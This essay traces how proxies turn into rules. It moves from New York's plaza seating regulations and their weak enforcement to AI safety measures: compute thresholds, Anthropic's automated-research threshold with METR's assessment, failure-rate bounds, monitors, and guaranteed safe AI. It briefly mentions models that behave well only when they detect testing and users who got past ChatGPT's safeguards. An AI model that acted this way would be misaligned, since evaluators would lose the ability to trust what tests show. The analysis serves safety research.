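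A lunchtime head count is itself a proxy for a lively plaza, but other observations suggest it was a fair one. At five of the most-used plazas, about 45% of people were in groups, compared with 32% at five of the least-used. People who go somewhere together have usually chosen to go there. The busiest plazas also tended to have a higher share of women, and Whyte found that women were choosier about where they sat.

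### From "sittable" to feet and inches

The city regulated seats rather than requiring a certain number of sitters. This is more practical because an official can measure a ledge on an architect's drawing before construction, while the number of sitters depends on the weather and the neighbourhood as well as the owner.

Whyte expected the best height for a seat to be about 17 inches. For several months, his observers recorded where people sat along the front ledge of the Seagram plaza, which rises from 7 inches at one corner to 44 at the other, and found them spread very evenly. He concluded that people will sit at almost any height between one and three feet, and the 1975 rules adopted that range.

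The 1975 rule on ledge depth came from a single ledge, at 277 Park Avenue. It was 30 inches deep, the shallowest Whyte found where people regularly sat on both sides. The rule therefore counted each foot of a 30-inch ledge twice, as long as people could reach both sides.

The rules deliberately gave no credit for steps, even though large numbers of people sat on the Seagram steps. The drafters feared that some builders would provide steps and little else. Whyte's own survey had counted surfaces that people sat on, whether or not they were meant as seats. The legal definition described where people sit less accurately, but it was harder to game.

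Whyte first considered requiring seating equal to about 10% of the plaza's area. He switched to linear feet because a seat's capacity depends on the length of its front edge, and extra depth adds little. At the most popular plazas, the total length of seating nearly equaled the perimeter of the whole site, including the building, and he thought builders could easily match that. The final rule, a compromise, required one linear foot of seating for every 30 square feet of plaza.

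A 6,000-square-foot plaza on level ground, facing one street, therefore needed 6,000 ÷ 30 = 200 feet of seating. At the minimum depth of 16 inches, that seating covers 267 square feet, or 4.4% of the plaza, a smaller share than Whyte had measured on any of the best-used plazas. If the plaza and its building stood on a site of 100 by 200 feet, Whyte's perimeter rule would have required 600 feet of seating.

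The current *Public Plazas* section of the New York City Zoning Resolution still requires 200 feet for this plaza, but most of the rules for measuring that length have changed.

| For a 6,000-square-foot plaza | 1975 rules | Current rules |
|---|---|---|
| Seating required | 200 feet | 200 feet |
| Height that counts | 12 to 36 inches | 16 to 20 inches, with exceptions for walls and seating steps |
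| Minimum depth | 16 inches, or 14 with a back | 18 inches, or 22 on a planter ledge |
| Depth that earns double credit | 30 inches | 36 inches |
| Credit for one movable chair | 30 inches | 24 inches |
| Steps | No credit | Seating steps and walls together, up to 30 feet |
| Seats with backs | 5% of required seating | Half of fixed seating, and all movable chairs |
| Kinds of seat | No minimum | Three |

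The 1975 code and today's have the same headline ratio, but a plaza that passed in 1975 can fail today. Suppose the owner provides 40 movable chairs and a low wall, 50 feet long, 18 inches high and 30 inches deep, usable from both sides. In 1975 the wall counted as 100 feet of seating and the chairs as another 100, which exactly met the requirement. Today the wall is too shallow for double credit, and the 15% limit on walls and steps cuts its remaining 50 feet to 30. The chairs count as 80. The total is 110 feet, little more than half of what the plaza needs, though the wall and chairs hold as many people as before. Adding 45 chairs would make up the length, but the plaza would still fail because it has only two kinds of seat and no backs on its fixed seating.

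The narrower range of heights reflects a new goal as much as a correction. Whyte's data showed that people would use a ledge 30 inches high, but most of the people he watched were young office workers. The Planning Commission wanted seats comfortable for a variety of users, and his counts could not show which heights would be.

The 1975 rules included one limit that his data had not supported. To discourage strip plazas, they required a plaza to be at least a third as wide as it was long. A similar limit remains in the code.

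### The argument over exact rules

Whyte had expected builders to oppose all this detail, but the attack came from members of a local planning board, who called the zoning too specific. They wanted broad directives, such as "make the place sittable", with officials and builders settling the details case by case.

Whyte admitted that the argument was persuasive, but thought ambiguity was the worse problem. He pointed out that most zoning bonuses are exact about what the developer gets but "mushy" about what the developer must provide in return. Cities had learned that they could not enforce vague conditions: "What you do not prescribe quite explicitly, you do not get." He also denied that loose rules give architects more freedom. Most builders do nothing far out of the ordinary, so without guidelines they copy the last builder.

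The 1961 plazas are weaker evidence than Whyte suggests that exact rules work better than vague ones. The 1961 rules were exact about area, granting ten square feet of extra floor space for each square foot of plaza. They failed because they left out seating, which an exact rule can do as easily as a vague one. New York never tried the board's rule, "make the place sittable", so nobody knows how it would have worked. Whyte's point about enforcement is stronger. An inspector who finds 40 feet of seating where the approved plan shows 200 has a case against the owner, but under the board's rule the owner could point to a couple of benches and call the place sittable.

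He was much less attached to the particular number. He wrote that almost any reasonable yardstick would have worked as well, and that the important thing was to have one. He believed that once architects had to think about making a place sittable, they would almost inevitably exceed the minimum. His view of the number has held up reasonably well, since the city has tightened nearly everything else and left the ratio alone. The plazas of the next thirty years showed that he was too hopeful about architects.

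Whyte wanted to encourage movable chairs, because people like to shift a seat into the sun or away from a stranger. He proposed crediting each one as 30 inches of seating, although most are about 19 inches wide. The Buildings Department, which had to check that owners met their obligations, opposed movable chairs altogether, because if somebody stole or broke them and the owner did not replace them, the plaza would fall below its required minimum of seating without any change to the building. Whyte doubted that the department would ever check, but conceded that fewer such amenities would make monitoring easier.

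Movable chairs had already worked in two small parks, Paley and Greenacre, which settled the matter. The Metropolitan Museum of Art later put out as many as 200 and left them there day and night, expecting that replacing chairs would cost less than paying guards to collect them. Whyte reports little vandalism. Both sides were partly right, because the chairs made plazas better but also made compliance depend on what an owner did every year after inspectors had approved the building. The 1975 rules therefore required owners to post a bond covering the chairs, trees and cleaning.

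### Spikes and the 2007 rules

Whyte thought that the 1975 rules had clearly improved new plazas, though he gives no count of sitters before and after. The Planning Commission agreed in 2007 that the later standards had raised quality, but city planners who visited the plazas still found many that lacked basic amenities or discouraged people from staying. Some had few kinds of seating, and others had spikes on the ledges or objects that blocked the view across the plaza. The commission blames these faults "at least partially" on outdated and inconsistent standards, but gives no figures for how common each one was.

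The spikes exposed a gap in the 1975 seating rules. As Whyte prints them, the rules specify how much seating a plaza must have but do not mention deterrents. An owner could install the required 200 feet of benches and put spikes on every other ledge. The plaza would meet the requirement but lose much of the kind of casual seating that had made the Seagram plaza popular. The rules also left owners free to place all the seats deep inside the plaza, which left the entrance bare and the whole place underused.

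The 2007 rules required owners to put one foot of seating within 15 feet of the street for every two feet of street frontage, to provide several kinds of seat, and to give half of the seats near the street a back. They generally did not increase the total amount of seating required. They also banned spikes, metal bars and "deliberately uncomfortable materials or forms" on surfaces that would otherwise make good seats. That last phrase is as vague as anything the planning board had proposed, but it is useful because nobody can list in advance every object that makes a ledge painful to sit on. The code also lets the commission waive its standards for a particular plaza, so some of the board's case-by-case judgement remains.

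Visibility was harder to specify. The commission wanted people on the street to see all of a plaza's main area, because open views make a place feel safe. Under the code, two points are visible from each other if a straight line can join them on the plan, disregarding permitted obstructions and changes of level. A plaza could therefore pass the test even if a large sculpture or a kiosk hid part of it from the street. Other limits, such as a maximum height of 18 inches for planter walls, partly prevent this.

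The planners also found owners who dimmed the lights to close a plaza unofficially. The 1975 rules already required plazas built under them to keep a minimum level of light throughout the hours of darkness, and clearer wording could do little about owners who ignored this. The 2007 rules added a check by requiring the owner of a new plaza to send the city a statement of compliance every three years, with photographs and an inventory of the amenities.

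### Good rules that owners did not keep

Ten years later the city comptroller, who audits city agencies, sent auditors to all 333 buildings with privately owned public spaces, which include arcades, lobbies and passages as well as plazas. The buildings' owners had received about 23 million square feet of extra floor area. The auditors found that 182 of the buildings, or 55%, broke the rules that applied to them. Restaurants had fenced off public areas for their customers, signs said that a space was private, and seats, trees and drinking fountains were missing.

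The audit behind the 55% failure rate judged each space by the rules in force when it was created. Of the 333 spaces, 161 dated from 1961 to 1976, when most needed no amenities. A bare strip of concrete from 1965 could pass as long as people could walk onto it, and inspectors cannot correct that because the fault is in the rule. A space failed if it lacked any required item, so the 182 failing spaces include some with minor faults and some that were completely closed. The problems were also intermittent. After the auditors had described six of the failing sites, Buildings Department inspectors visited them and confirmed the problem at only three.

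At 108 Fifth Avenue the rule was adequate and the owner ignored it. The building gained 11,455 square feet of floor area in 1986 in return for a space with seating, artwork, a drinking fountain and other amenities. In July 2013 somebody complained that the seats had gone. An inspector came eight days later, found no seating and no sign, and issued two violations. The owner paid a fine. When the auditors visited three years later, the seats were still missing and the planter ledges had spiked metal railings. At 410 East 58th Street, a hotel lobby now stands where the plaza should be, in violation of even the 1961 rules, which required little beyond an open space.

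Owners faced little risk of being penalized by the department. It inspected a space only when someone complained, and it had not inspected 275 of the 333 for compliance in at least four years. At 151 of the buildings the rules did not require a sign, so passers-by had no way to know there was anything to complain about. In four and a half years the department issued 18 violations at 10 sites, with fines totaling $50,600. If all 182 failing sites had been failing throughout that period, the fines averaged about $62 per site per year.

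The auditors found problems at 41 of the 58 sites the department had inspected (71%) and at 141 of the 275 others (51%). The inspected sites probably did worse because the department went where people had complained, and people complain about bad plazas. But the figures show that a visit often failed to fix the problem. Poor timing contributed. The department took until October 2012 to check a complaint made in May about barriers around a café's outdoor tables, and by then the barriers were gone. After a visitor reported that a guard had turned him away on a weekend, the inspector came on a Monday and found the plaza open.

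The department accepted most of the auditors' recommendations but refused to inspect on a regular schedule, to visit all 333 sites, or to time its visits to the season of the complaint. It said it was responsible for more than a million buildings and had to put public safety first. That priority is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the department wouldn't at least visit the 182 sites on the auditors' list.

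The New York City Comptroller's *Final Letter Report On The Follow-up Review* (2017) states that auditors returned that summer to 34 of the 182 failing sites and found 32 still failing. The department had visited eight of the 34 since the audit, each time in response to a complaint from the public. By then the city had enacted the New York City Council's *Local Law 116* (2017), on reporting and publishing information about the spaces. The department now agreed to inspect them regularly.

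Enforcement did increase. The New York City Department of Buildings' *Local Law 116 of 2017 Annual Report* (2018) counts 101 violations, more than five times as many as in the whole period the auditors examined. The department's 2019 report counts 113 and its 2020 report 28. Later reports use a slightly different measure, the number of complaints that led to enforcement action, which was 77 in the 2022 report and 48 in the 2023 report. None of these totals measures how many spaces comply. A fall from 113 to 48 could mean that owners behaved better, fewer people complained, or inspectors were less strict.

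### The call for systematic enforcement

In August 2026 a new comptroller, the Manhattan borough president, several other elected officials and a group of civic organisations wrote to the buildings commissioner after touring the spaces of Lower Manhattan with him. Their letter, New Yorkers for Parks' *Recommendations for Improving NYC's Privately Owned Public Spaces (POPS)* (2026), says that some were welcoming and well kept, while others were hard to recognise as public, lacked required amenities or seemed designed to keep people out. It puts the citywide total at more than 590 spaces and 3.8 million square feet. (The auditors' 333 was a count of buildings, some of which have more than one space.)

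The letter praises the department's recent work on access and auditing, but recommends that the city put systematic enforcement first, with penalties high enough that owners do not treat them as a cost of doing business. Stronger enforcement would help at places like 108 Fifth Avenue, but not at a 1961 plaza that already meets the undemanding rules that apply to it. For older spaces, the letter proposes incentives to modernise and new conditions whenever an owner needs the city's approval for something else.

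The complaints continued that autumn. WNYC's *New York City has hundreds of privately owned public spaces* features Wade Phillips, who began filming his visits to these spaces after security staff told him to leave one in Midtown. In *Privately owned public spaces should actually benefit the public*, Garodnick (2026) argues that many remain uninviting or inaccessible. Neither gives a new count. New Yorkers can report problems through the city's 311 line, but, as the August letter points out, they first have to know about the spaces.

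## Turning AI safety properties into numbers

Regulators and developers can't measure an AI system's safety as directly as an inspector can measure a plaza's seating with a tape. They have instead tried four kinds of numbers: the amount of computation used to train a model, estimates of what the model can do, the rate at which it fails in trials, and a mathematical bound on the chance that it breaks a formal rule.

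### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union and California both use it as a proxy for dangerous capability. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations counts as having "high-impact capabilities" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the most serious risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The law places its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, on frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Both thresholds still applied in late 2026.

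The usual estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of training tokens (the words and word fragments it learns from). The six comes from counting operations. To process one token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

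6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is 63% of the EU threshold and about 6% of California's. Trained on the same amount of text, a model would cross the EU threshold at about 111 billion parameters and California's at about 1.1 trillion.

As with walking distances to parks, the result depends on the measuring rule. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token would come to 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, less than the 70-billion-parameter model. The formula also leaves out later stages of training. California's definition includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer has to add their operations.

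Training compute is only correlated with how dangerous a model is, just as the medical bills used as a proxy for patients' needs were only correlated with those needs. If a programming error wasted half of a training run and the developer had to run it for twice as long, the compute count would double but the model would be no more dangerous. Errors in the other direction, where a dangerous model stays under the threshold, are more worrying.

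One cause is the computation used when a model runs. A user who has a model make 10,000 attempts at a problem and keeps the best one uses 10,000 times as much computation as a user who takes the first answer, and may get a far better result. The training count is the same for both. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's guess that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more compute than the public does.

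Distillation is another cause. A developer can train a small model on text written by a large one, and the small model picks up much of the large one's ability. If a "teacher" with a trillion parameters writes a trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, the writing takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Training a "student" with 8 billion parameters on those tokens takes another 4.8 × 10²². The recitals of the EU Act count the generation of synthetic data, but the total is still only about a fifth of the threshold. This total leaves out the teacher's own training, which might have taken 10²⁶ operations.

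Better algorithms make a training-compute threshold a weaker proxy for capability, even if nobody tries to get around it. Suppose new methods halve the computation needed for a given capability every year. Three years after a legislature sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a training run of 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations would produce the capability that the threshold was meant to catch. A fixed threshold therefore misses more of its intended targets each year, while ordinary commercial models exceed it as their training runs grow.

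There is still a good case for keeping compute thresholds as a first filter. A developer can calculate training compute from its plans, before the model exists, whereas capability tests need a finished model. The calculation is easy, and an auditor can check it against records of chips and electricity. A threshold also spares small firms and university groups, which can't afford training runs of this size. Because the filter is only used to choose whom to examine, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold faces just some extra testing and paperwork, so a regulator can set the threshold low.

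That defence works best when regulators have other ways to identify a model. The European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ if other evidence suggests it is as capable as models above the threshold. California's definition uses only compute, although a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027. Without such a correction, a distilled model or one whose developer stopped training just short of the threshold goes unexamined.

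### Capability thresholds

Several AI developers have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds at which they will add protections. Capability is a more direct measure of danger than compute, but someone has to turn a phrase such as "can do the work of a researcher" into a measurement. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has struggled to do this for its threshold on automated AI research. That threshold reflects a worry that models which help build better models could speed up AI progress beyond people's ability to keep it safe.

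An earlier version of the threshold, AI R&D-4, concerned a model that could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company tested for this indirectly, using "rule-out" tests made up of tasks such a researcher should be able to do. It reasoned that a model that failed them could not do the job. A high score proved much less, because a model might pass every test and still lack something the job requires.

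The method stopped working when models began to pass the tests. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025 reports that the model scored 0.604 on a suite of research tasks, where any score below 0.6 would have ruled out the threshold. On another test, writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, the model passed 69% of the complex cases and needed 90%. Anthropic also surveyed 18 technical staff, most of them heavy users of its coding tool. The survey would rule out the threshold if fewer than half thought the model could replace a junior researcher and the median estimate of its boost to productivity was below threefold.

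None of the 18 thought that Opus 4.5 had crossed the threshold. Their median estimate was a 100% improvement, or twofold, but the mean was 220%, or 3.2-fold. If the company had specified the mean instead of the median, the model would not have cleared the survey. The median is still a reasonable choice, because one or two very high estimates can pull up a mean.

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had "saturated" most of the automated tests, according to its system card, as quoted by lifearchitect (2026) in *The Memo*. It scored so high that the tests could no longer help to rule anything out. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post, cites one task on which an experimental setup made the model's program run 427 times faster. Anthropic had associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work. The company's case now rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

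*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* objects that if a model passes every test for a property, its developer should either presume that it has the property or admit that the tests were inadequate. Anthropic could fairly answer that a rule-out test was never meant to show that a model has the property. But Anthropic would then be admitting that the tests were inadequate, since a developer whose models pass every rule-out test has no test left.

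The survey was a weak replacement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed it with access to the questions. Its key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 49%. Five of the 16 respondents initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the others, to clarify what they had meant. After that, 15 put the chance below 50%, and one never answered the question directly.

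METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. It also raised a more basic problem with the threshold. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while humans only chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously without any model having replaced a researcher.

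*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold in Anthropic's current policy. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before. If an index of capability used to rise by *g*₀ points a year and now rises by *g*, the threshold is *g*/*g*₀ = 2. For the doubling to count, the company must also find it plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of it, and likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

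Through the summer of 2026 Anthropic judged that it had not reached this point. In July it wrote that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its researchers and did not cross the threshold for acceleration. In August it again rated the risk from automated research as "low", though rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found it less confident than before, now that even the best task-based tests had saturated. The August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner recounts that METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. The data are too uncertain to distinguish that from 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July.

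METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026, after its staff had spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the figure in the earlier system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included unreleased models.

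| Estimate of acceleration | Factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 system card (Infobae) | 1.7 | |
| METR's calculation from the August report (Zinner) | 1.97 | |
| METR, from the benchmark index (thezvi) | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| METR, overall judgement (thezvi) | about 2 | 1.3 to 3 would not surprise it |

The ranges for METR's two November estimates both include 2, so neither shows whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. According to Infobae, METR also warned that the index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The factor of 1.9 depends on the baseline as much as on the current pace, and if a fair baseline were 15% higher, it would fall to about 1.65.

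Averaging can also hide a danger that an index is meant to detect. For example, if an index gave equal weight to ten areas of ability and AI doubled the pace of progress in cyberattacks alone, the index would rise only 1.1 times as fast, far below the threshold.

Staff surveys gave a much larger number. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people had answered quick polls with little thought. Even an accurate estimate would not mean that the company was progressing 12 times as fast. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes the other half 12 times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 ≈ 0.54 of the original time, which is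 a speedup of only about 1.85 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of the speedup to Anthropic's use of AI in research. This is also a problem for compute thresholds. If a developer can nearly double its pace of progress without a matching change in how fast its training runs grow, a given number of operations will not indicate the same level of capability for long.

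Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He argued that the details would have shown competitors how to go faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models. METR's judgement deserves more weight than Anthropic's alone, but readers have to take much of it on trust.

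Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the company as saying it based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card assessed a single model, while the filing described where the company's research is heading.

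The policy allows this because it applies if Anthropic comes to "observe or expect" a doubling. Including expectations makes sense because benchmark scores show how fast research was going when it produced the models under test, so a company that waits for them will act late. Anthropic had admitted in a filing on 2 November that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. The company has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and its forecasts were among the material that METR could not publish.

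A company has little obvious reason to claim falsely that it has crossed a safety threshold, although one about to sell shares might want to show investors how fast it is progressing. The larger weakness is in what happens after the threshold is crossed. Anthropic's plans include recording critical development work, using AI to look for security threats and concerning behaviour, and testing its models and safeguards more thoroughly. Its policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic will not commit to following them alone. At the time of the filing, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

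### A tolerated failure rate

Unlike capability thresholds, which concern what a model could do, many specifications limit how often a system fails in use. A specification might require that a customer-service system give dangerous medical advice in no more than 1% of conversations, or that a self-driving car need rescuing no more than once in a given distance. The failure rate is a proxy for reliability, and testers estimate it by running trials and counting failures.

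Suppose that a system goes through *n* trials without failing. Its true failure rate, *p*, need not be zero, because a system that rarely fails will often get through a short test. If the trials are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as an upper bound the value of *p* that would make the clean result only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. With 300 clean trials, the 95% upper bound is about 3/300, or 1%. Testers need about 3,000 clean trials to support a rate of one in a thousand, and about 3 million for one in a million.

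The 95% means that the method gives a wrong bound at most 5% of the time. For example, a system that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles with no intervention, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. By the rule of three, the 95% bound is three failures per million miles. A car that fails once per million miles on average would have a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure, so the conclusion can't be stronger than "probably".

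Retesting can invalidate the bound even if no one lies. If a developer tests 14 versions of a system, each of which fails 1% of the time, there is about an even chance that at least one will complete its 300 trials without a failure. A report that mentions only that version makes it look better than it is. Counting failures honestly also requires more trials. One failure in 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and to support a bound of 1%, testers would need roughly 475 trials with no more than one failure.

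Testers can also easily run trials that are not independent. If a tester writes ten requests and rewords each of them 30 times, but the system always treats the rewordings alike, the 300 trials count as only ten, and the upper bound is 26%. The bound also holds only if testers recognise every failure. If they miss half, 300 trials with no recorded failures support an upper bound of about 2%.

Even a perfect calculation covers only the situations the testers sampled. Suppose 90% of a medical chatbot's users write in English and 10% in Welsh, and all 300 trials were in English. The result bounds the failure rate in English at 1%, but the system might fail every time in Welsh, which would put the overall rate as high as 10.9%. Testers can fix that gap by sampling both languages, but they can't sample conditions that don't exist yet. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become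 more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them. A million test miles among cautious drivers would then be a poor guide to the cars' safety.

Attackers make the problem worse because they choose their requests. If a system gives way to 1% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who learns from each refusal will do better. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, OpenAI and outside testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its precautions within a day. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave well only then. The count of failures will not reveal this, though evaluators may be able to spot it in the model's written reasoning.

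Combining safeguards can achieve lower rates. If two monitors each miss at most 1% of dangerous outputs, and their misses are independent, at most 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, get past both. Testing the pair directly to that standard would take about 30,000 trials with no failures. But if both monitors were trained on the same data, they may miss the same outputs, in which case the second adds almost no protection.

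The threshold should depend on how often people use the system and how bad a failure is. If a tool answers a million requests a day, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 failures a day, which may be tolerable if the failures are clumsy wording. If a failure could kill somebody and the operator will accept only one such failure a year, the permitted rate is one in 365 million requests. Confirming that rate by the rule of three takes more than a billion trials without a failure.

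### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to prove that a system is safe, partly because nobody can run a billion trials of every dangerous situation. Dalrymple and colleagues call this family of approaches guaranteed safe AI. Each approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability of a violation, that others can check.

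The factory compressor shows how the components fit together. The specification is that the compressor's temperature never exceeds 180 F, the point at which its seals begin to fail. In the world model, the temperature rises by at most 3 F a minute while the line is running, the sensor is wrong by at most 10 F, and the line stops within five minutes of a shutdown order, after which the temperature no longer rises. The controller orders a shutdown as soon as the sensor reads 150 F. If the line starts cool, the true temperature at that moment is at most 160 F. It can rise by at most 15 F more before the line stops, so it never exceeds 175 F. This proof covers every possible run, including ones no tester has tried.

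The proof covers them only as far as the world model is accurate. If a blocked vent lets the temperature rise by 6 F a minute, the compressor can reach 190 F and the seals fail, even though the proof contains no mistake. The specification can also be incomplete. This one, like the factory's original rule, omits the bearing in the conveyor motor.

For more complicated systems, the guarantee may be an upper bound on the probability that the system breaks its specification. People still have to choose the acceptable probability, and Dalrymple and colleagues think societies should ideally do this through collective deliberation. They compare their proposal to the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the value of theory, but bridge engineers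 had the advantage that everybody agrees on what counts as a collapse.

Harm is much harder to define. Even successful surgery injures the patient, so a useful definition has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which also requires a formal account of causation. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general, though they cite theoretical proposals for both. Critics think this difficulty rules out the approach in the cases that matter most. Proponents have suggested, for example, that a DNA synthesis machine should make a sequence only if there is a proof that the risk of harmful use is low. That specification would need a mathematical definition of which sequences are harmful, which depends on what an unfamiliar virus would do inside a human body.

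Proponents reply that a specification doesn't need a general definition of harm. It can forbid particular states in a particular setting, and it can be stricter than necessary. A specification for an insulin pump might require that the patient's blood glucose stay above 70 milligrams per decilitre, without defining health. Sometimes the verifier can prove that, at any moment, a simple emergency cut-off could still keep the temperature below 180 F, which is easier than proving that an AI system always controls the compressor well. The AI system can then be as complicated as its designers like.

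Proponents similarly answer doubts about the world model by saying that it has to be true but does not have to be exact. A bound such as "at most 3 F a minute" is useful even if nobody can predict the temperature to the nearest degree.

These replies work well for pumps and compressors, but much less well for a chatbot that might manipulate a lonely user. Almost any reaction to a conversation is possible, so a world model broad enough to be certainly true would rule out very little, and a verifier that relied on it would have to reject every useful chatbot. An emergency cut-off can't make users forget what they have already read. Critics complain that advocates of guaranteed safe AI cite simple, closed systems to argue that it is feasible, and powerful general systems to argue that it is necessary. On present evidence, the complaint is fair. The approach could realistically be used to limit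 what AI systems can do to machines whose physics is well understood, but nobody has yet shown how to write the specification for a system that mainly talks to people.

A written specification also helps people find omissions, even when the proof is infeasible. An engineer reading the compressor's specification can notice that it omits the motor bearing and add a second temperature limit before a fire starts.

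## When meeting the measure harms the goal

A flawed proxy can still do some good. An employer who hires on test scores gets staff who are less capable than their scores suggest, but more capable than staff picked at random. In worse cases, raising the proxy leaves people further from their goal than when they started. Mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have tried to work out what determines which outcome occurs.

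### Four ways the link weakens

Manheim and Garrabrant call their four mechanisms regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They often occur together.

The regressional effect comes from noise. Suppose an employer tests 1,000 applicants. Their ability, G, follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Luck on the day adds an independent error with the same spread, so the score is M = G + luck. The variances add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score will be about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. Ability and luck contribute equally to the spread of scores, so the best estimate is that half of the top score, about 2.3, comes from ability and the other half from luck.

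If the employer could see ability directly, it could hire an applicant with an ability of about 3.2, so the noise removes almost a third of the possible gain. Testing a million applicants would raise the top score to about 6.9 and the top scorer's ability to about 3.4. Ability keeps rising as selection gets stricter, but the gap between score and ability grows too. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure can avoid this gap. With noise of this kind, stricter selection does no harm, though the person hired is less able than the employer expected from the score.

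The extremal effect appears when selecting on a proxy leads to values outside the range where anyone has observed how the proxy relates to the goal. One cause is a model that was too simple. Suppose that *x* bags of fertiliser add 2*x* − 0.1*x*² tonnes to a field's yield. One, two and three bags add 1.9, 3.6 and 5.1 tonnes, which looks like a straight line of about 1.7 tonnes a bag. An adviser who uses that line to pick the most productive fields will choose one with 20 bags and expect an extra 34 tonnes. In fact, 20 bags add nothing, and 25 bags reduce the yield.

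The relationship between a measure and its goal can also change abruptly at a threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. The readings may predict storm damage well up to that speed, but beyond it, two storms with similar readings can do very different amounts of damage.

In the causal effect, acting on the world breaks the relationship. A model of wind speeds may describe a valley correctly, but a hundred windmills built using it will slow the wind. Much depends on where people intervene. A teacher who trains pupils in exam technique raises their marks on two tests at once, and afterwards a pupil's mark on one test may be a weaker guide to their mark on the other. An infection raises a patient's temperature, which raises the thermometer reading, so a drug that only lowers fever improves the reading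 but leaves the infection alone. The crew that points a fan at the compressor's sensor changes only the reading.

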